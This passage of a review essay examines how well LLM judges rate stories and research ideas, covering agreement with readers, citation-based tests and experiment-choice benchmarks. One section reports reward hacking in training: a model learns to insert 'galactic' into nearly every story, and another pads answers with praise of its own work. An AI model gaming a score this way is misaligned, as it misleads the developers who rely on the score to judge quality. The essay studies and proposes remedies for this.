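| Best model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Model trained to give reasons before answering | 72% |

The best scoring model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so training helped a small model outperform much larger ones. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a similar result for whole books, where an 8-billion-parameter model trained on readers' reviews matched human ratings better than GPT-4o did.

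The drop to 72 percent may have happened because the trained model learned from reasons written by GPT-4.1, a weaker judge that was right only 70 percent of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that reasoning harms judgement in general. The untrained judges all explained themselves before answering, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without reasons.

By contrast, *Beyond Correctness* seems to show that reasoning helps, but its evidence depends heavily on one model. That reward model, which reasons before choosing, scored 81.8 percent on the paper's English pairs, while four reward models that output only a number averaged 52.7 percent across English and Chinese. Two other reasoning models scored only 57 and 63 percent in English, and the best of the number-only models also reached 63.

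### What the votes measure

Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. In one winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. The losing stories were more often dry or confusing, but few had bad grammar.

The team also built a simple model from 32 interpretable features. It predicted 61 percent of the votes correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A protagonist's self-reflection, witty dialogue and warm family scenes were associated with winning, while long passages of world-building were associated with losing. Some of these patterns reflect good storytelling, and others probably reflect what people enjoy when scrolling through a forum. The researchers acknowledge that votes may also depend on an author's reputation or on when a story appeared.

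The team tried six prompts and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so the judges may have been predicting Reddit users' taste instead of using their own standards.

To test the trained judge on new stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts, then showed people the stories the judge had ranked best and worst for each prompt. People chose the top-ranked story 56.4 percent of the time. That is low for a comparison between the top and bottom of a large batch, but it isn't directly comparable with the 78 percent figure, which is based on vote totals from many readers, while each choice here came from one reader. If every reader had a 56.4 percent chance of choosing the top-ranked story, a majority of 11 readers would choose it about 67 percent of the time.

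The judge did worse on writing that experts had assessed. It was right on 68 of 144 pairs (47 percent) based on the Torrance Test study, and on about half the pairs in three of four other sets of writing comparisons. This judge is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to please Reddit users, but not for a literary magazine.

### Picking one story out of four

*STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which a judge has to pick the best story from each of 1,133 sets of four. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 66.3 percent, Grok 3 scored 62.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.8. Several general reward models did worse than guessing, including one that scored 14.9 percent.

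If a judge's errors follow a bell curve, finding the best of four stories 66 percent of the time, as GPT-4o did, takes about as much skill as finding the better of two 83 percent of the time. By that measure, GPT-4o's score is higher than the 73 percent for Reddit pairs. The labels may have made the task easier, however. Four other language models ranked the stories first. When they broadly agreed, people only checked the majority's ranking, and they ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A high score therefore partly measures agreement with other language models.

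The researchers also trained a judge, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. The version based on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 percent, up from 53.5 before training. The version based on Llama scored 61.4, below GPT-4o and Grok 3.

Existing judges did worse on the sets in which a human story was the right answer, and StoryReward did better on them. That doesn't prove that StoryReward recognises good human writing. About 30,000 of its training pairs matched a human story with a machine rewrite, and the human version was always labelled as better. A judge could also score 100 percent on these test sets just by recognising human prose. To rule this out, the test also needs sets in which readers preferred a machine story to a human one.

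In a more practical test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward and five general reward models then each picked one story per premise. People ranked the pick from StoryReward's Qwen version above a general model's pick 68 to 75 percent of the time and below it 14 to 26 percent of the time. But all five general models had scored under 50 percent on the main test, and this comparison didn't include GPT-4o, the strongest competitor.

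### Other languages and other lengths

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven LLM judges on 200 Persian literary texts. Most of the texts are only a sentence or two long, so they aren't really stories. People wrote half of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five native speakers rated each text from 1 to 3. The table shows the judges' average Spearman correlation with those ratings, and the last column shows the reliability of the five speakers' average rating.

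| Criterion | Human texts | Machine texts | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The result for creativity on human texts is close to the Llama judge's. When there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.23 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.34.

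The judges' correlation with human ratings was more than five times as high for originality as for attractiveness, even though people's ratings were no more reliable for originality. Disagreement among the human raters therefore can't explain why the judges did so badly on attractiveness. The rubric may explain some of the difference. Under it, judges had to look for clichés and unexpected word combinations when scoring originality, but for attractiveness they had to decide whether rhythm, imagery and tone worked together.

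The usual remedies didn't consistently help. Modarres and colleagues tried scored examples, majority votes and a debate in which three models could revise their scores after seeing one another's. They also had three judges compare each text with another on the same topic, which worked less well overall. Rewording the questions changed the scores a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fluency scores before and after the rewording had a correlation of only 0.33.

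A count of the different words in a text, leaving out very common ones, had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of elaboration. Even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.75, because the ratings were not fully reliable. In texts this short, people's ratings of elaboration may mostly reflect length.

In *Literary Language Mashup* (Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges were again too generous, especially to machine writing. The study used Spanish microfictions, which are very short but complete stories. Five literature professors gave six microfictions written by people an average of about 2.6 out of 5, while five LLM judges gave them about 3.8. Sixteen keen readers gave six microfictions written by machines about 2.5, while 16 LLM judges gave them nearly 5.

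The judges agreed better with people about how the texts ranked. Like the professors, they gave their highest scores to the two microfictions by the most experienced author. But each test had only six texts, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The paper also reports that two of the judges differed from the keen readers by only 0.1 points on average, which doesn't fit a gap of more than two points between the groups.

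In a third experiment, three newer judges, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o, scored the 48 stories from the Torrance Test study. All three gave the *New Yorker* stories the highest average, between 4.11 and 4.62, and GPT-4's stories between 3.68 and 4.25. LLM judges therefore don't always prefer machine writing. But this was an easy case, because it compared leading authors with models from 2023 or earlier. The judges may also have seen the published stories in training.

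Generous scores are also a problem with longer fiction. *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to score chapters from 4,000 popular Chinese web novels, then chapters that 24 models had written from synopses of 100 of those novels. Ten of the models scored at or above the 96th percentile of the human novels. But the models, unlike the novelists, had been given the eight scoring criteria in their instructions, including the quantity of metaphors and the frequency of sensory descriptions.

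The judge also gave high scores to 25 novels that had won a major Chinese literary prize, which is some evidence that it can recognise good writing. But a judge that rates prize-winners above web serials can still overrate machine prose, so these percentiles don't show that readers would prefer the models' chapters to nearly all web novels.

### Why one study finds almost no agreement and another 73 percent

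The Llama judge's correlations and the Reddit result are in different units, but a Kendall correlation is easy to convert into a share of pairs. If there are no ties,

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + Kendall correlation) / 2

By this formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73 percent on the Reddit pairs is equivalent to a correlation of 0.46. The Llama judge's correlation of 0.23 for creativity would be equivalent to about 61 percent, and its 0.01 for surprise to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

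The creativity result is worse than 61 percent once ties are counted. The judge's scores for the 100 human stories totaled only about ten points below the maximum, so most pairs of stories must have tied at 5. Counting ties as half right gives roughly 55 percent. A judge that has to answer "A" or "B" can't leave pairs tied, and direct comparison can reveal real differences that ratings on a scale miss, as Landesberg found with GPT-5.

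The choice of pairs also matters. Suppose the scores from readers and judge both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. If readers' scores for two stories differ by d standard deviations, then

chance of picking the better story = Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge is right 54 percent of the time when the stories are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, 66 percent when they are one apart and 79 percent when they are two apart. Fein and colleagues removed the closest pairs, which would raise any judge's accuracy, while Tutone and colleagues kept all their stories.

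The Reddit labels also combine more opinions. Every Reddit story had at least ten upvotes, while Tutone and colleagues had about 2.2 ratings per story. If two readers' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, an average of 2.2 ratings has a reliability of about 0.49, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at 0.70. Noise in the human ratings can lower a correlation, but it can't explain why the judge gave all 100 machine stories a 5 for creativity.

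These differences in method don't explain everything. *Beyond Correctness* also used pairs with a clear gap and controlled for length, yet its untrained judges barely beat chance. It used only texts from language models, removed those with serious errors, and required at least two of three trained raters to prefer the winner. A Reddit pair can include a confusing story, which is easier to notice than a difference in style between two competent texts. The two studies also measure different preferences, since forum users vote for what they enjoy and the trained raters followed a rubric for creativity.

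In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Gemini 3 Flash was about as useful as one more human annotator for judging stories on fairly concrete criteria, such as whether the events were logical and the narrative complete. Its scores for 200 stories had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three annotators, while one annotator had a correlation of 0.40 with the median of the other two. This comparison slightly favours the model, because a median of three people is more reliable than a median of two.

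In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people 89.9 percent of the time on 100 samples, while people agreed with one another 91.6 percent of the time. These figures are the highest of all, but percent agreement doesn't correct for chance. The judge's agreement with people was slightly lower than people's agreement with one another on quality and slightly higher on diversity, where comparing the judge with the annotators' combined verdict may have raised its score.

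### When a judge's score becomes a training target

Developers also use judges to train models to write. The model writes several stories for each prompt, the judge scores them, and the training makes the better-scoring stories more likely. A common method called GRPO calculates

advantage = the story's score − the average score of its group

and makes stories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 stories, one set in space that scores 6 and 15 others that each score 5. The average is 5.06, so the space story has an advantage of 0.94 and each of the others has −0.06. Whatever made the judge prefer the space story, the model will now write more like it. If the judge has even a slight weakness for space stories, thousands of repetitions can make the model write little else. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score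 without improving the work.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* when they trained a Qwen model on the scores of the 78-percent Reddit judge. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's score on EQ-Bench, a separate writing test, fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

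EQ-Bench also relies on an LLM judge, so the falling score isn't evidence of what readers would think. Some of the fall may be chance, since the peak is the best of many measurements. But even without a judge, it's clear that something is wrong when nearly every story contains "galactic". A judge that scores one story at a time can't detect this repetition.

The team's remedy adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the judge seems to reward and can add one to a list. A second model checks every new story against the list, and each habit it finds costs the story half a point:

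reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the story

With the penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, although the judge's own scores were lower than before. The penalties can only cover habits that the other model detects. Retraining the judge on the habits already found didn't stop reward hacking.

Other judges have encouraged different habits. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model that learned to add explanations and praise of its own work to its answers. On average, its answers contained about seven times as much of this text as those of a model trained with the paper's own method, and were about 45 percent longer overall.

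A judge can be accurate on its test set and still fail in training, because training changes the stories it judges. The Reddit judge had learned from forum users' stories, and the Qwen model's stories became less like these as the model changed. *POLARIS* (2026) therefore uses a leading general model as the judge, which follows a detailed rubric and must quote evidence from the story. Three of the rubric's criteria penalise faults found by comparing machine stories with human ones. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge that analyses plot, characters and originality before choosing between stories.

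A general model isn't necessarily a better training judge, because a useful training judge has to distinguish between stories by the same model. Agreement figures based on human stories don't measure this ability. If the Llama judge scored a group of 16 machine stories for creativity, it would probably give them all a 5. Every advantage would then be zero, and the model being trained would learn nothing from the group.

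Using a judge to pick the best of 16 stories is less risky than training on its scores, because the model doesn't change in response to them. During training, developers can have people compare stories from successive checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one, and stop training when readers no longer prefer the newer stories. Between those comparisons, developers can track which unusual words are spreading across stories for unrelated prompts, which would have caught "galactic" without a judge.

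## Checking judgements against later results

Most tests of a judge, human or machine, compare its verdicts with other people's opinions, which may also be wrong. Research ideas allow a stricter check, because someone can carry them out and compare the results with the verdicts. This takes months of skilled work, and earlier researchers had usually done it for only one or two machine-generated ideas.

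### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study in which reviewers had rated machine proposals as more novel than human ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Random assignment stopped researchers from picking ideas they already liked.

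Forty-three researchers finished their projects, 19 with human ideas and 24 with machine ideas. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Each handed in the code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. The reviewers found that both groups had followed their ideas about equally closely and written equally good code, so careless work on the machine ideas is unlikely to explain the findings that follow.

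The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments.

| Criterion | Human: before | Human: after | Change | Machine: before | Machine: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

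The machine ideas started ahead on every criterion and finished behind on every criterion.

### Why the drop is clearer than the final gap

With only 43 projects, none of the final differences between human and machine ideas was statistically significant. The difference between the two groups' drops was significant on all four criteria. Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation between good and bad ideas. That works only if ideas that score well early also tend to score well later:

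variance of the change = variance before + variance after − 2 × r × (SD before) × (SD after)

The correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.17 for the machine ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. If the correlation is near zero and the early and late scores vary equally, the standard deviation of the changes is about 1.4 times that of the late scores. Subtracting the early scores therefore probably made the comparison noisier.

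The drops still gave a clearer result than the final scores, because the difference between the machine and human drops was large enough to outweigh the extra noise. On effectiveness, the machine ideas began 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and ended 0.66 behind, so they fell by 1.83 points more, which is 2.8 times the final gap. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the machine ideas compared with the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better in the end. Counting all 181 reviews separately does make the human ideas significantly better on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but several reviews of one project aren't independent.

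Some of the drop may also come from chance in which ideas were selected. The 24 machine ideas started at 6.00 for effectiveness, although machine ideas in the original study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, below the human average of 5.13. Since early scores predicted later ones so poorly, most of the machine ideas' extra lead would probably have disappeared anyway. Measured from the original averages, the machine ideas fell by about 1 point more than the human ideas, rather than 1.8.

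### What reviewers noticed after the experiments

Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers could see that some methods hardly beat a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy use of computing power, which they had rarely mentioned when they read the proposals.

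Some machine-written proposals were too ambitious to carry out in three months. Six of them called for people to assess a model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had praised the plan in one of these proposals to recruit native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. Leaving out these six projects didn't change the main result.

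The one-point drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since a method doesn't become less new when it fails. The later reviewers were mostly reading a worked-out method, which may be easier to recognise as a variation on something familiar. The overall score in these reviews also correlated highly with every other score, so reviewers' overall opinion may have influenced their novelty scores (a halo effect).

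The machine ideas came from a 2024 model, so their final scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The finding about the reviewers is less likely to become outdated. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for the machine ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement about the machine ideas it was −0.32, but with 24 ideas the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.10. These figures suggest that two or three expert reviews of a proposal are a poor guide to how that project will turn out. They don't prove that experts can't foresee results at all, because noise in both sets of reviews would hide a moderate relationship.

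### Scoring ideas by later papers

Paying for 100 hours of work on every idea isn't practical for most evaluators. A cheaper method is to give a model only old literature, have it propose ideas, and check whether other researchers later published something similar.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, did this for ten topics in AI, with June 2023 as the cut-off. The comparison set was 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. A program computed an embedding of each idea, found the 20 closest papers, and kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper has an impact score:

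impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a leading conference published it

An idea gets the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if nothing matches.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 ideas after reading a paper and searching for related ones, and another 100 from the name of a topic alone. The ideas based on reading had an average HindSight score of 0.297, 2.5 times the others' average of 0.119. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two sets almost equally for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas based on reading, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. Among the other 100 ideas the correlation was −0.14, which could be chance.

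The negative correlation may not be due to a flaw in the judge. If many groups soon publish work similar to an idea, the idea was probably an obvious next step in 2023, and a good judge of novelty would give it a low score. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity and that a zero may only mean nobody has tried the idea yet.

Citations also seem to affect the score less than the formula suggests. A few papers have far more citations than the rest, so rescaling leaves most papers near zero. The median score for the ideas based on reading was 0.403, the score for an idea that resembles a conference paper with a rescaled citation count near zero. These ideas also averaged nine matches, compared with 3.3 for the others, so they had more chances of matching a conference paper.

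The model could also have learned about some of the later papers during training. Jiang describes its training cut-off of December 2023 as a six-month safety margin, but that date is six months after the literature cut-off. One of the successes was an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a popular method for controlling image generators, which came out in August 2023, between the two cut-offs.

### What a missing match means

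*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) examined whether ideas that match no later paper are bad or just overlooked. Agents running on six models searched literature up to 2025 and wrote proposals. An LLM judge compared the proposals with papers from 2026. Eleven reviewers then scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which was which.

| Gap between papers and proposals, out of 100 | Matched | Unmatched |
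|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Feasibility | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Expected success | 14.8 | 25.8 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that unmatched proposals are weaker. Reviewers did expect these proposals to succeed less often, but the overall ratings do not show this difference. Expected success is only a forecast, and forecasts of this kind did badly in the execution study. Reviewers also identified 86 percent of the proposals as machine-written.

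The same study gives two better reasons not to treat a match as a sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the 2026 papers more often than any other model's, but reviewers gave them by far the lowest ratings. Also, only 4 to 7 percent of the 2026 papers, depending on the field, shared their approach with any of the five most similar papers from that year, so most published research would count as unmatched by a strict standard. HindSight's match rate of 81 percent probably means that its embeddings were finding papers on the same subject rather than with the same idea.

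### Predicting citations directly

Another test uses ideas from published papers instead of invented ones. A language model reduces each paper to its core idea, without the results, and a judge compares the ideas in pairs. The evaluator turns the judge's choices into an Elo ranking and checks it against citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations.

One trial of this method compared models' judgements of 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models to reason with the citations each paper received in its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when they were told that only citation velocity mattered. When Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often revealed some of the results, the correlation was still only 0.525. The test was hard because every paper had at least 20 citations,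 so the models had to rank successful papers against each other.

Training helps models predict citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) sorted computer science papers into five classes, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. Given a paper's goal and idea, GPT-5 chose the right class 27.7 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing. A small Qwen model trained on about 35,000 examples was right 48.0 percent of the time.

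That model was trained and tested on papers from the same years, 2010 to 2024, so, unlike a forecaster, it could learn which subjects had become popular and apply this to other papers from the same period. Training it on papers up to 2018 and testing it on later ones would show whether it can predict anything new. Kale and colleagues then used its predictions as a reward for training an idea generator, which could learn to propose ideas on subjects that used to be popular.

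*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with a high expected number of citations. In one of its examples, the trained judge correctly picks the paper with more citations, based partly on how general the topic is and how citations tend to build up. Those are sensible ways to predict attention, but they don't require judging whether the idea is right.

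### Why citations are a poor stand-in for quality

Researchers cite a paper because they build on it, but also because it is famous, because everyone in a crowded field cites it, or because they disagree with it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) looked at 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers whose findings failed to replicate gained about 16 more citations a year than those whose findings held up. In a sample of citations made after a failed replication, only 12 percent mentioned the failure, so criticism doesn't account for the difference. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

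Citations also arrive too slowly for most evaluations of new ideas. An article on VoxEU covers more than a million papers from 2001 and measures novelty by whether a paper cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first two years or so, but more likely from the fourth year on. After 14 years, their odds of being in the top 1 percent were 40 percent higher. HindSight counts citations over at most 30 months, and the citation-velocity trial counted them over 15 months, so both probably penalise the most original work.

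Expert opinion and citations can disagree even after several years. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference for seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with citations, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.22 among rejected papers, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), which suggests that the accepted papers were too similar in quality for scores to track citations closely. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if reviewers had recognised good work that never became popular.

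### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

Some research problems give a result within hours that needs no interpretation. For instance, someone who trains a small language model on a new selection of text can measure how well it predicts other text. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight such problems to compare how well people and models choose experiments.

The person or model being tested describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports the score, and the person or model then decides what to try next. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each problem, after spending 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. The best human attempt on each problem became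 the standard.

The main measure compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever side did worse:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, and an average attempt cost $282 instead of $9,123. It refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed its result. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

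The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and the results varied greatly between them. The figure for the newest models is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared those models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converted the result using Claude Opus 5.0's own comparison with the experts.

### Good experiments and poor forecasts

This seems at first to conflict with the models' poor results on TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but its multiplier on four of the TasteVal problems was 1.12, about the same as the best experts'.

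A judge in TASTE reads two proposals, often for different problems, and has to choose before anyone has tried either. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed, success is measured by a number, and a bad guess wastes a few hours of computing. If only one in five of a model's experiments improves its score, it still has an 89 percent chance of finding at least one improvement in ten experiments, and the scores show which one worked. Someone choosing between two three-year projects doesn't get this kind of feedback.

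Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. As a baseline, they used a simple rule that guesses the next score will equal the last one. The best models closed only about half the gap between the baseline's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. Models can therefore choose experiments as efficiently as experts while still being fairly poor at predicting the result of each one.

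When the team hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with could see their scores. Still, the drop is in the direction one would expect, because much real research has no agreed score to follow.

TasteVal doesn't test whether models come up with original methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final entries, and it found no components that were new to the literature. Most entries adjusted or combined existing methods. The same was true of the experts' entries, so the lack of originality may be due to the problems as much as the models. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a problem is worth solving, which is a large part of what reviewers of proposals have to decide.

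### What could count as a later result for a story

A story can't be run to measure whether it works, but some of what readers do after finishing it is easier to trust than a rating out of five. The studies of stories described earlier mostly recorded what people thought straight after reading. Abel and Johnson's test of what people would give to finish a story came closer to measuring behaviour, but people still made that decision partway through reading.

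Readers' memory of a story would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could give each reader one story, wait a month, and ask what happened in it. If half the readers could still describe the ending of one author's stories and 40 percent could describe the other's, the evaluator would need about 385 readers per author for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The stories should be equally long, and the evaluator would need some other evidence of quality, because people also remember stories that disgusted them.

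Rereading is a stricter test because it takes the reader's time. A month after reading a story, readers could choose between rereading it and reading a new one by a different author. This would suit stories enjoyed for their prose better than detective stories, which lose much of their interest once the reader knows who did it. On a serial fiction site, developers could instead count how many readers of the first chapter reach the tenth. That measures interest over weeks, but a writer can also raise the count by ending every chapter on a cliffhanger.

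Publication is easy to count but harder to interpret, because an editor's decision to accept a story is another judgement, like a prize jury's. Editors may reject a good story because the magazine recently ran a similar one, and they reject many submissions for lack of space. To check judgements against acceptance, an evaluator would have to send comparable human and machine stories to many magazines, with the editors' consent, since some refuse machine-written work.

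Lasting readership is closest to what people usually mean when they call a story great. It has the same weaknesses as citations, but to a greater degree, since publicity, film adaptations and school reading lists all keep books in print. It also takes decades to measure, and by then nobody will be using the model that wrote the story. But it would still be useful for assessing the judges. If evaluators keep the stories and today's ratings from critics, ordinary readers and LLM judges, someone could later check which group had picked the stories that people went on reading.
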